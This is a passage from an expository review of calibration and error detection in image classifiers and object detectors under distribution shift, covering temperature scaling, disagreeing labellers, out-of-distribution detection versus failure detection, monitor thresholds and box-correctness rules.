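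The kidney study uses falling coverage as a warning that the population has changed. This seems sensible, but computing coverage requires the true labels, so the warning may come late. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) describes a method that needs no new labels because it uses the classifier's predictions in their place. On three standard image datasets, this recovered part of the lost coverage but made the prediction sets larger.

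### The first large comparison

When temperature scaling became popular in 2017, researchers had tested it almost entirely on data from the same source as the data used to fit it. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison on data that differed from the training data. They tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks on 80 distorted versions of each test set, made with 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths. They also ran tests on rotated handwritten digits, newsgroup posts and 37 million online advertisements.

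The comparison included temperature scaling and several methods that average over more than one version of a network. The ensemble here averaged the probabilities of ten networks, each trained separately from a different random starting point. Dropout switches off different random parts of one network on each of many runs and averages the results. Variational inference learns a range of plausible values for each of the network's parameters instead of a single value.

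Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the distortion grew. Temperature scaling had a low ECE on the original and slightly distorted images, but its ECE rose steeply with stronger distortion. On the advertising data, where Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift by scrambling some of the inputs, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than leaving the network uncorrected. Ensembles did best on most measures, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Making a single network larger did not help at medium or high distortion.

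Tomani, Gruber and colleagues tried a simple remedy in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* (2021). They added random noise of varying strength to the calibration images before fitting the temperature, then tested 11 networks on kinds of distortion that the noise did not imitate. Temperature scaling with clean calibration images gave two of the networks a higher average ECE than no correction, in one case 14.3% instead of 6.3%. Noisy calibration images gave a lower ECE than clean ones for nine of the 11. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, ECE was 20.2% without correction, 17.6% after temperature scaling with clean images and 8.3% with noisy ones.

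### Eight natural shifts

Artificial blur and noise are easy to add in graded amounts, but a new scanner or a new country may change images in other ways. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore used eight classification tasks with shifts that had arisen naturally, or at least without image-corrupting software.

| Dataset | Task | What differs in the new images |
|---|---|---|
| EMBED | Breast density in mammograms, 4 classes | Scanner |
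| CameLyon | Tissue slides, 2 classes | Staining, at other hospitals |
| CXR | Chest X-rays with or without a finding | Scanner, patients, how common disease is |
| RETINA | Diabetic eye disease, 5 grades | Camera, country, how common each grade is |
| iCam | Animals in wildlife cameras, 182 classes | Location, how common each species is |
| Living17 | Broad groups of living things, 17 classes | Subtypes within each group |
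| Entity30 | Broad groups of things, 30 classes | Subtypes within each group |
| DomainNet | Objects, 345 classes | Photographs replaced by sketches, paintings and clip art |

They trained 420 networks. Some started from random parameters, in six architectures, and others from foundation models, which are large networks already trained on a huge general collection of images. They combined each of five training methods with each of ten ways of correcting the scores afterwards, and measured ECE and the Brier score on the original and the shifted images.

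Networks that started from foundation models were substantially better calibrated on shifted images, whichever correction the researchers applied. Size does not explain this, since larger networks tended to be worse calibrated among those trained from scratch. Ensembles of three networks also consistently beat their individual members, and the best results came from ensembles of networks built on foundation models.

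Methods designed for shift had little advantage. One of them, energy-based calibration, sets a separate temperature for each image from the overall size of its logits. It had outperformed competing methods on artificial corruptions, but its fitting also uses a small set of images unrelated to the task. Roschewitz and colleagues added the same images, which were photographs of textures, when fitting plain temperature scaling, and set the target for each to an equal probability for every class. Temperature scaling then did at least as well. Among methods fitted with the textures, they found no statistically significant differences. A second method, which adjusts the temperature according to how far an image lies from familiar ones in the network's internal features, helped a lot on the mammograms, made some results worse on the tissue slides and changed little on three other datasets.

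It is odd that pictures of textures improve the calibration of a mammography model. They probably do this by raising the fitted temperature, because temperature scaling can only make the scores on textures more equal by lowering confidence on all images. Lower confidence suits shifted images, where accuracy has dropped, but it makes the scores too low on the original images. Roschewitz and colleagues found this trade-off on five of the eight datasets, where better calibration under shift tended to come with worse calibration on the original images. For ensembles, which already tend to be less confident than their members, the textures often made calibration worse even on the shifted images.

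The training method could also make a large difference if the scores weren't corrected afterwards. Label smoothing trains a network towards slightly less than full certainty, and entropy regularisation changes the training loss according to how spread out the predictions are. Together they gave an ECE 50% lower than standard training on the shifted Living17 and Entity30 images, and the lowest ECE of the five training methods on seven of the eight datasets. After a correction such as temperature scaling, however, no training method consistently beat the standard one.

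### Transfer of value

These results show that an ECE published for a benchmark is not a reliable guide to the ECE at a new site. The value usually changes, and it can rise or fall.

Hekler and colleagues, who had found recent ImageNet models underconfident, also tested older and recent models on ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 newer photographs that other researchers had gathered by the original ImageNet procedure. ECE rose by 1.6 to 5.1 percentage points for the older models but fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the recent ones, even though their accuracy also fell.

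The improvement comes from two errors that partly cancel. Suppose a network is right on 86% of its original images with an average confidence of 77%, a gap of 9 points. On harder images, its accuracy falls to 74% but its confidence only to 71%, so the gap shrinks to 3 points. If temperature scaling had first raised its confidence on the original images to 86%, its confidence on the harder ones might be 80%, and it would be overconfident by 6 points. Hekler and colleagues saw a similar effect in a recent model called EVA. Temperature scaling made its ECE 1.8 points worse than no correction at the fourth of five strengths of artificial corruption, and 3.4 points worse at the fifth.

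This resilience did not carry over to medical images. When Hekler and colleagues retrained the networks on skin photographs and tested them on corrupted versions, calibration error rose along with classification error in every architecture. They conclude that the earlier result came from how the networks had been trained, especially on vast numbers of similar web images, and not from the networks' design.

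Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied an actual change of hospital in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* They trained two networks, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121, on 191,027 chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection to estimate the probability of a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and of fluid around the lung (pleural effusion). They fitted a temperature for each condition on 202 other CheXpert images, then applied the networks and temperatures unchanged to about 1,800 images from MIMIC-CXR, another hospital system's collection.

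| Network and condition | ECE at the new hospital, uncorrected | ECE after temperature scaling | Average confidence when wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, collapsed lung | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0.833, 0.864 |
| ResNet, fluid | 0.181 | 0.181 | 0.721, 0.764 |
| DenseNet, collapsed lung | 0.049 | 0.046 | 0.791, 0.819 |
| DenseNet, fluid | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.702, 0.741 |

Before any correction, the ResNet's ECE for fluid was 0.100 on CheXpert and nearly doubled after the change of images. For collapsed lungs, the same network's ECE fell from 0.080 to 0.022 with the same change of images. Part of this apparent improvement may be an artefact, since spreading 202 images over 15 bins will make almost any score look miscalibrated.

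The ECE of 0.022 is also less impressive than it looks, because only 5.9% of the new patients had a collapsed lung. A program that gave every patient a probability of 5.9% would be useless for diagnosis, but it would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of about 0.056. By Brier score, the ResNet (0.049) was slightly better than this program and the DenseNet (0.057) was no better.

Zhang and colleagues stress that temperature scaling increased confidence on wrong answers in all four cases, which could mislead a clinician. They are right about the danger, but the increase follows from the fitted temperatures, which were all below 1. In a task with two outcomes, such a temperature raises the confidence of every answer, right or wrong. The more informative result is that the correction fitted to the 202 CheXpert images did not usefully improve ECE at the other hospital.

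Recalibrating on images from the new site can sometimes restore calibration. Mehrtens and colleagues restored conformal coverage with 1,000 images, and fitting a single temperature can take fewer. But the number of rare cases often matters more than the total. At the 3.5% rate that Zhang and colleagues give for CheXpert, their 202 calibration images contained about seven collapsed lungs, too few to check whether high predicted probabilities of that condition are accurate. Someone also has to label the local images. Methods that recalibrate on unlabelled images often fail when the new images differ greatly from the old, according to *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (Penso, 2025). Recalibration may also need repeating, because the mix of images can keep changing, sometimes because of what the system itself does.

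### When experts disagree on the label

Labels as well as images can differ between hospitals. When training their networks, Zhang and colleagues counted findings labelled "uncertain" in CheXpert as positive, but they left such cases out of the test at the new hospital. Choices like this affect measured calibration because ECE compares confidence with the labels.

Some images have no single obvious label. Suppose that for each of 100 photographs of moles, seven out of ten dermatologists say melanoma and three say harmless. A dataset that records the majority vote will label all 100 as melanoma. A network that predicts melanoma with confidence 1.0 is then perfectly calibrated, and one that predicts it with confidence 0.70 is underconfident by 30 points. If we instead check each prediction against the opinion of a randomly chosen dermatologist, the network with confidence 0.70 is the calibrated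 one.

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, take the second view. Let $\tilde{Y}$ be the label that a randomly chosen expert would give to image $X$. A classifier that predicts class $\hat{Y}$ with confidence $\hat{P}$ is calibrated in their sense if

$$P(\tilde{Y} = \hat{Y} \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

Temperature scaling with majority labels can worsen calibration against individual labellers. In an artificial example with three clusters of points, the labellers agreed on two clusters and split 70 to 30 on the third. Temperature scaling reduced expected calibration error (ECE) against the majority labels from 3.3% to 1.1%, but raised it against individual labellers from 6.3% to 9.6%. The majority vote hides the disagreement, so fitting to it favours high confidence even on points where labellers disagree.

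The problem also occurs with real labellers. CIFAR-10H contains about 51 human labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. A ResNet-50 matched the standard labels 97.3% of the time. Measured against individual people's labels, its ECE was 5.0% before correction and 4.3% after temperature scaling with majority labels. Fitting the temperature to everyone's labels raised it from 2.03 to 3.18 and reduced ECE to 1.5%. Using one randomly chosen person's label per image worked just as well, because over thousands of images such labels reflect the disagreement in the right proportions. A hospital could therefore get most of the benefit by keeping one randomly chosen reader's answer per image instead of a panel's verdict.

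The gaps were much larger on skin images. For one network on ISIC 2019, which covers eight skin conditions, ECE against simulated individual readers was 18.7% after ordinary temperature scaling and 9.8% when the fit used individual readers' labels. Tao and colleagues generated nine labels per image from a table of how often dermatologists confuse one condition with another, so an easy melanoma divided the simulated readers as much as a hard one. The results depend on that assumption and might differ with real readers.

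Calibration to expert opinion isn't always what a doctor needs, either. When a biopsy can settle whether a mole is malignant, the useful probability is the chance of a positive biopsy, which could be far from 70% even if 70% of dermatologists say melanoma. Where no further test exists, as with some gradings, agreement with a typical expert may be the best target available. In either case, a calibration figure means little unless its authors say whose labels they used, because a hospital with different experts can get a different figure from the same images.

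### Transfer of ranking

Rankings of methods carry over better for broad choices than for narrow ones. Ensembles did best on most measures in 2019 and were still among the most effective methods on natural shifts in 2025. Ovadia and colleagues found nearly the same ranking on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On handwritten digits, the smallest benchmark, variational inference was by far the best method under shift, but they had trouble getting it to work at all on larger problems.

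Calibration results on the original images do not reliably predict how methods will rank on shifted images. Ovadia and colleagues report that better calibration on the original test set did not usually lead to better calibration on shifted data. Roschewitz and colleagues compared two ways to calibrate an ensemble. Applying temperature scaling after averaging the networks' probabilities often gave the lower ECE on the original images, but on every dataset, applying it to each network before averaging gave the lower ECE on the shifted images. A team that tested only on the original images could easily choose the procedure that is less well calibrated on shifted ones.

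Hekler and colleagues asked whether calibration advice based on ImageNet holds for medical images. They retrained ImageNet networks on four medical collections: 780 breast ultrasound images, 10,015 skin photographs, 5,586 chest X-rays of children and 109,309 scans of the retina. On ImageNet, the Vision Transformer was better calibrated than ConvNeXt, with an ECE of 3.8% against 9.4%. The order was reversed on all four medical collections. ConvNeXt and the older ResNet, which both use convolutions to detect local patterns such as edges and textures, were better calibrated and more accurate than the transformers.

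The best correction method also changed with the images. On ImageNet, isotonic regression and a method that fits smooth curves to the scores beat temperature scaling for every network, but temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable on the medical collections. Small calibration sets may explain some of this, since flexible methods need more data, though Hekler and colleagues do not isolate the cause. Their experiment shows that advice about which method to use can fail in a new field. Because they retrained every network, it does not show that the ranking of already trained networks changes when they are moved to a new hospital.

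Zhang and colleagues report a reversal of that second kind, but in diagnostic accuracy rather than calibration. For collapsed lungs, the DenseNet had the higher AUROC on CheXpert (0.935 against 0.914) and the lower one at the new hospital (0.810 against 0.836). Heat maps of what the networks responded to suggest a reason. The DenseNet responded mainly to the upper right lung in 15 of 18 confident correct detections and in all eight of its confident false alarms. Zhang and colleagues suspect that many CheXpert patients had a lung collapse caused by a catheter inserted on that side, so the network learned the usual location in that hospital's patients instead of the appearance of a collapsed lung.

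The explanation is plausible, but the reversal itself is uncertain because the two networks may have been equally good on CheXpert. The CheXpert test had about seven positive cases, and the ResNet's 95% interval, 0.809 to 0.989, easily included the DenseNet's result. The intervals at the new hospital also overlapped.

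## Whether flagging unfamiliar inputs catches errors

Engineers who use an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector to catch errors assume that networks do well on images like their training data and badly on others. This is often true, but networks also get some familiar images wrong and some unfamiliar ones right. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues illustrate both exceptions in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) with examples from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

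| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar image** | An ordinary photo of a cat, classified as a cat | An ordinary photo of a frog, misclassified |
| **Unfamiliar image** | The cat photo at four times the brightness, still classified as a cat | A brightened photo of a dog, classified as an airplane |

A perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector flags both images in the bottom row and neither in the top row, so it rejects a correct answer about the cat and accepts a wrong one about the frog.

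The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is unclear. The network was right on 94% of the original photos, 80% at double brightness, 55% at triple and 38% at four times. If an engineer counts the double-brightness photos as unfamiliar, a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs rejects four right answers for every wrong one. If the engineer counts them as familiar, the detector accepts all of them, including the errors.

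### Objects outside the list of classes

A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 will mislabel any photo of a dinosaur, because none of the ten classes is dinosaur. Flagging such a photo as out-of-distribution (OOD) therefore always catches an error. This is the most favourable case for OOD detection, and many OOD benchmarks consist of such images.

Nobody can list in advance every input a system will receive in an open environment. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a software tool for comparing detectors, gives the example of a traffic-sign network trained on pictures from Nevada. The network might be given a picture of a sign in the rain, a European sign or a billboard with an elephant on it. The rainy sign still belongs to one of the network's classes, the billboard belongs to none, and the European sign belongs to one only if it means the same as an American sign.

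Adding an "anything else" class helps only if the engineer can guess what the other inputs will look like. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network rejected bottles and cans well, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They point out that new objects keep appearing in driving and that each one is different.

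### How detectors score an image

Most detectors compute a single score for each image from an already trained classifier and flag the image if the score crosses a threshold. The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability. But softmax discards some information, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If a photo of a cat produces the logits 4, 2 and 1 and a photo of a teapot produces 2, 0 and −1, both get a maximum probability of 0.844.

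The energy score keeps the overall size of the logits. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026), a paper on OOD detection, gives it as

$$E(x) = -\log\left(e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}\right),$$

with lower energy indicating a more familiar image. The cat has an energy of −4.17 and the teapot −2.17, so a threshold of −3 would flag only the teapot. This works to the extent that familiar objects produce larger logits than unfamiliar ones.

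Other detectors use the features, the list of numbers that a network computes for each image just before the logits. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance. From the training images, the engineer computes the average features $\mu_c$ of each class $c$, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how much the features vary around those averages. An image with features $h(x)$ then gets the score

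$$d(x) = \min_c \; (h(x) - \mu_c)^\top \, \Sigma^{-1} \, (h(x) - \mu_c),$$

which is its squared distance from the nearest class. The matrix makes a deviation count for more where ordinary images vary little. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1, another has 10, and the two vary independently, then a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the score in the first feature and 0.25 in the second.

### Uncertainty, distance and unfamiliarity

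Li, Lu and colleagues argue that none of these scores measures whether an image is unfamiliar. Maximum probability and energy measure, roughly, how uncertain a network's choice of label is. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label fits and the choice is uncertain. The scores separated these photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks can also label unfamiliar images with high confidence. Across 14 models, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, scores of this kind accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

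Flagging inputs by their distance from the training data fails when the network has not learned features that separate the new objects from the old. A network can learn to classify airplanes, cats and trucks without learning how cats differ from dogs. When Li, Lu and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance in such a network to flag dogs as unfamiliar, the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

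Larger networks have richer features but did not remove the problem. Li, Lu and colleagues tested how well features could separate familiar classes from new ones by training a linear classifier on images of both, although a real detector would have no new-class images to train on. Even with the features of a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult set of new classes was more than 5 points below perfect. The researchers call this error irreducible, which is a bit strong because a more flexible classifier might separate more of the images. The existing detectors did worse than the linear classifier.

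### Errors that a perfect detector misses

Guérin and colleagues proposed judging a runtime monitor directly by the errors it catches. If $f(x)$ is the network's answer and $\Omega(x)$ the true one, the scope of the model is the set of inputs it gets right:

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}.$$

Out-of-model-scope detection means flagging every input outside a network's scope, which is the set of inputs it classifies correctly. This is failure detection with unfamiliar images included in the test. Unlike the set of familiar images, the scope depends on the network, and anyone with labelled data can check whether an image is in it.

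The experiments used three collections of small images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. Each collection was paired with nine unfamiliar ones. Three showed other kinds of object, three were brightened, blurred or pixelated copies, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate changes meant to make a network fail. Running every pairing on two network architectures gave 54 tests.

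Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector by using their knowledge of where each image came from. When the unfamiliar images showed new objects, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests. It did worse on altered images and attacks, where it also rejected many correct answers. They conclude that very good OOD detection results can give a false impression of safety.

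The share of errors that a perfect OOD detector misses depends heavily on the mix of images. Suppose a network misclassifies 700 of 10,000 familiar images and all of 10,000 images of new objects. The detector flags every new object but misses the other 700 errors, or 7% of the total. If there are only 100 new objects, it still misses 700 errors, which are now 87.5% of the total. If a system rarely receives unfamiliar images, even a perfect detector could therefore miss most of its errors.

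They then compared six real monitors. Four used maximum probability or energy, each with and without ReAct, a method that first clips the highest values in the network's last layer. The others were the Mahalanobis distance and Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the features of the training images and flags any input whose features fall outside them. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors, but its advantage did not show in the results for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. The benefits of ReAct were also clearest when the monitors were tested on catching errors. An engineer who chose a monitor by its OOD results could easily miss the one that catches the most errors.

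These comparisons gave the monitors an advantage because each used the threshold that worked best on the test itself, which an engineer would not know in advance. The exception was Outside-the-Box, which needs no threshold.

### Jaeger's comparison across kinds of shift

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) made a similar criticism in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. Researchers in several fields claimed to detect a classifier's failures, but each field used its own tests and rarely compared its methods with the others'. OOD researchers tested almost only on images from new classes. Jaeger and colleagues give the example of a classifier of apes and bears, which could be shown a blurred ape, a breed of ape that was not in the training data, a meerkat or a house number. Both ape images still have a right answer, and for most applications it is unrealistic to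 assume that all failures come from images like the meerkat and the house number.

They therefore compared methods from all these fields on six datasets, including tissue slides and wildlife-camera pictures. The tests covered ordinary images, images with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, images of unseen types within known classes, and images of new classes. They used both convolutional networks and vision transformers.

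No published method beat maximum softmax probability across all the tests. This score, taken from a single run or averaged over 50 runs with dropout, was best or close to best in every test except those with new classes. Three more elaborate methods did not consistently beat it even on the datasets their inventors had used. One of these, ConfidNet, trains an extra network to estimate the probability of the true class.

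The results for a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 show how much the kind of shift matters. The figures are areas under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), in percent. AURC is the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all thresholds, so lower is better.

| Test images | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Original test images | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Unseen types within known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
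| Corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New objects from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New objects from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

Distance was better for two of the three collections of new objects but worse everywhere else, and by far the worst for unseen types within known classes. We should expect this if distance responds to unfamiliarity, because the network often classified unfamiliar types correctly.

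Small gaps in this comparison mean little, partly because AURC overweights very confident errors, as Traub and colleagues, including Jaeger, later pointed out. Also, when a network is very confident, a computer may round many different probabilities to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, storing the logits with 64 bits instead of the usual 32 raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.86 to 0.95. Rounding may therefore explain some reported improvements over softmax.

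### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies mostly confirm these results. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews this newer work and reports that elaborate scores rarely beat the simple ones at failure detection. It also cites a benchmark on medical images under distribution shift in which no score was best in every setting.

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) compared scores for separating a classifier's errors from its correct answers on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Maximum probability reached an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.82 for a simple feature distance from the training data. Combining maximum probability with entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, also gave 0.92, but adding the distance lowered this to 0.88. The study used one trained network and a cruder distance than Mahalanobis, so it is weak evidence about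 the best distance methods. An AUROC of 0.82 is still far above chance, so the distance does help identify errors, but in this study it was less informative than the confidence score the classifier already produced.

Combining two scores can work better than using one when some of the images are unfamiliar. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026), Li, Sha and colleagues accept an answer only if it passes one threshold on an OOD score and another on maximum probability. They tested an ImageNet network on a mix of ordinary and unfamiliar images and counted every accepted unfamiliar image as an error. Adding the Mahalanobis distance to maximum probability reduced the average error rate among accepted answers from 9.8% to 7.7% when the unfamiliar images were very different from ImageNet, but only from 24.1% to 22.6% when they were similar. These gains are optimistic because the measure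 uses the pair of thresholds that worked best on the test images at each level of coverage, which means that adding a second score can never make the result worse.

Training can also improve one ability while weakening the other. When Li, Sha and colleagues trained a network with CutMix, a method that pastes parts of training images into one another, the network became better at flagging handwritten digits as unfamiliar, but its confidence scores became less useful for picking out its errors on ordinary images.

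### Setting a threshold for an unknown threat

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a working monitor has to use a single threshold. The usual choice accepts 95% of familiar images. The other 5% are false alarms if the network classified them correctly. A camera that takes ten pictures a second could therefore trigger an alarm every two seconds on average with nothing unusual on the road.

Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) studied the choice of threshold in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, using the same three image collections and nine threats as Guérin and colleagues. They had 24 monitors, and the aim of each was to reject wrong answers. For each one, they took labelled images, tried every possible threshold and kept the one that gave the best balance between catching errors and accepting right answers. They repeated this with four sets of images:

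- familiar images only;
- familiar images and examples of the threat that the monitor would later face;
- familiar images and examples of the eight other threats;
- familiar images and examples of all nine threats.

Knowing the threat in advance worked best. Without that knowledge, using only familiar images gave the best balance, and adding the eight other threats did not help. Dang and colleagues suggest that such a mixed collection spreads the scores too widely because it contains both strange-looking images that the network classifies correctly and barely altered ones that it misclassifies. Including the right threat in the collection made no measurable difference because the other eight diluted it.

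Familiar images alone can be enough to set a threshold, because the network also makes mistakes on them. The engineer still has to choose how to balance catching errors against raising false alarms. A common choice is to use F1, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are correct. But flagging every image can score well on F1. If the network gets 70% of the images wrong, flagging them all catches every error and makes 70% of the alarms correct, for an F1 of 0.82. In early experiments, 116 of 864 thresholds chosen by F1 rejected every image.

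With familiar images alone, Dang and colleagues recommend the g-mean,

$$\text{g-mean} = \sqrt{\text{share of errors rejected} \times \text{share of right answers accepted}},$$

which is zero for a monitor that rejects everything. A monitor that rejects 70% of errors and accepts 90% of right answers has a g-mean of 0.79. One that rejects 50% and accepts 95% has 0.69. Thresholds chosen this way gave a better balance than the 95% rule. F1 with the rarer kind of image repeated until the set was roughly even gave more cautious monitors, which missed fewer errors but rejected more right answers.

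A threshold chosen for one kind of unfamiliar input may be far from the best one for another. Li, Sha and colleagues chose a pair of thresholds using CIFAR-10 pictures as the unfamiliar images, then tested them with handwritten digits. The chosen threshold on maximum probability was 0.927, but the best one for the digits was 0.371. The chosen pair had an F1 of 26.0 out of 100, compared with 31.9 for the best pair. Using two scores still beat using one.

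The best score also depends on how the inputs have changed. Azeem and colleagues compared the scores of 19 monitors for a network that reads handwritten digits. GradNorm was the best at detecting digits with added noise, with an AUROC of 0.89, but its AUROC was 0 on digits with inverted colours, because it rated practically every inverted digit as more familiar than every ordinary one. The Mahalanobis distance detected inverted digits perfectly but was no better than guessing when the contrast had changed.

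Gogulapati used 1,000 labelled images to choose a threshold that guarantees, with at least 95% confidence, an error rate below 5% among accepted answers on familiar images. When the monitor used entropy, it accepted 85% of the test images, and 2% of the accepted answers were wrong. The guarantee assumes that future images come from the same source, so it does not cover an unknown threat.

### When a novelty alarm is still useful

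A defender of OOD detection can reply that failure detection needs a task with defined right answers, which may not exist. Jaeger and colleagues accept this for anomaly detection on unlabelled data. For example, a factory that photographs its products to find unusual ones has no classifier whose errors it could count, so it makes sense to test whether the detector finds unusual products.

Another reply is that any unfamiliar input calls for caution, even if the network classifies it correctly. Azeem and colleagues argue that a network's answer on such an input is unreliable whatever its confidence, and that a safe system must at least detect this. An engineer who has never tested a sign reader in snow does not know its error rate there, and a few correct answers would not establish it. In response to an alarm, the car could slow down and save the pictures for someone to label.

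This is a good reason to have a novelty alarm if caution has little downside and the detector picks up new inputs. But detectors often miss new objects, and each false alarm has a downside. Li, Lu and colleagues add that for many mild changes, such as noisy pictures or images from another hospital, a network that classifies the images correctly is preferable to one that only flags them. In one of their experiments, training a network to give low confidence on unusual images improved its detection of most kinds of new object but lowered its accuracy on altered versions of familiar ones by more than 10%.

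An alarm also may not show how the system should respond. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested several detectors on a CIFAR-10 network and found that they separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones well. But the scores for different kinds of unfamiliar image overlapped heavily, so they were a poor guide to the kind of image. A car should respond differently to a dirty lens than to an unknown animal on the road, but both could produce the same score.

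In 2022, Guérin and colleagues wanted researchers to judge detectors by the errors they catch instead of the unfamiliar images they catch. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), including Guérin, treat monitors for errors and monitors for unfamiliar images as complementary. Their example is a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. They still call OOD detection at best a rough proxy for errors, but they note that the European aviation safety regulator stresses the need for it. They add a third monitor, which checks whether the aircraft is within the conditions its designers specified, such as position, speed and weather. This monitor can catch a landing in forbidden weather even if the runway picture looks ordinary and the network is confident.

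## What "correct" means when the output is not a single label

We can infer that a system is safer from a good benchmark score only if "correct" has a clear meaning for the system's outputs. For many parts of a car or robot, more than one definition is sensible. An object detector draws boxes around objects and gives each box a class and a confidence. A segmentation network labels every pixel, and a motion forecaster predicts paths.

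### How much overlap makes a box correct

Evaluators usually compare a detector's box with one that a person drew, using intersection over union (IoU). This is the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. Evaluators commonly count a box as correct if its class is right and its IoU is at least 0.5, but some require 0.75.

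For two boxes of the same width $w$ and height $h$, shifted by $d_x$ and $d_y$ pixels,

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{(w-d_x)(h-d_y)}{2wh-(w-d_x)(h-d_y)}.$$

If a box is 2 pixels too far right and 1 too low, its IoU is 0.87 for a pedestrian 32 pixels wide and 96 high, but 0.30 for one 4 pixels wide and 12 high, so the same error makes only the small box wrong. For this reason, Zhang and Su (2026) argue in *Correctness Metric Matters* that IoU is a poor standard for infrared drone images, in which the median person is 12 pixels wide and 19 high.

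They propose a score based on distance, which is $e^{-d/15.6}$ for boxes of equal size whose centres are $d$ pixels apart. Among the boxes their detector matched to a person, 80.2% were correct by the usual IoU rule and 97.1% by a distance rule that requires only a score above 0.5. A detector that gave all these boxes a confidence of 0.80 would be almost perfectly calibrated by the IoU rule but 17 points underconfident by the distance rule.

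The distance rule is very lenient at that cutoff. It accepts a box up to 10.8 pixels off, nearly the width of the median person, and a box that far from one of the smallest people might not touch them at all. That may be accurate enough for a rescue team that only needs to know where to look, but not for driving, where it matters whether a pedestrian is on the kerb or in the road.

### Missed pedestrians

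Once there is a rule for which boxes count as correct, the simplest calibration measure is detection expected calibration error (D-ECE). It groups boxes by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its precision, the share of its boxes that are correct. Objects without a predicted box don't enter the calculation.

Suppose there are 100 pedestrians, and a detector reports 80 boxes, each with confidence 0.95. Of these, 76 are correct, each for a different pedestrian. Precision is 76/80 = 0.95, which matches the confidence, so the calibration error is zero even though 24 pedestrians have no correct box.

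Most detectors drop boxes below a confidence threshold and report the rest. Suppose this detector had also produced 20 boxes at 0.60, of which 12 were correct, and 40 boxes at 0.20, of which 8 were correct, with each correct box again matching a different pedestrian.

| Reporting threshold | Boxes reported | False boxes | Pedestrians missed | D-ECE | Object-level error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
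| 0.1 | 140 | 44 | 4 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 80 | 4 | 24 | 0 | 0.24 |

Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 leaves calibration perfect but increases the number of missed pedestrians from 4 to 24. If the low-confidence boxes had been badly calibrated, dropping them would have improved D-ECE. *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (Park, Sobolewski and Azizan, 2024) reports this effect in real detectors. Across thresholds from 0 to 1 on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, measures like D-ECE were lowest near 1, where almost no boxes remain.

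Their alternative, object-level calibration error, averages over real objects instead of boxes. The last column of the table gives a simplified version for a single class. A pedestrian whose box has confidence $p$ adds $(1-p)^2$, and a missed pedestrian adds 1, so the value in the bottom row is (76 × 0.05² + 24)/100 = 0.24. For a detector called Cal-DETR, this measure was lowest at a threshold of about 0.3, which is a sensible setting in practice. But a box on an empty stretch of road overlaps no real object, so it adds nothing to the error. The measure therefore ignores the 44 false boxes in the top row, though each could make a car brake.

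Good detectors behave much like the one in the missed-pedestrian example. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, recalibrated 14 detectors and tested them on COCO. The best calibrated of them, Co-DETR, had a precision of 89.9% and found 77.3% of the objects, so it missed more than one in five. An image classification system can send an image to a person when its confidence is low, but a missed object has no box and no score that could trigger a handover.

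### What the confidence should stand for

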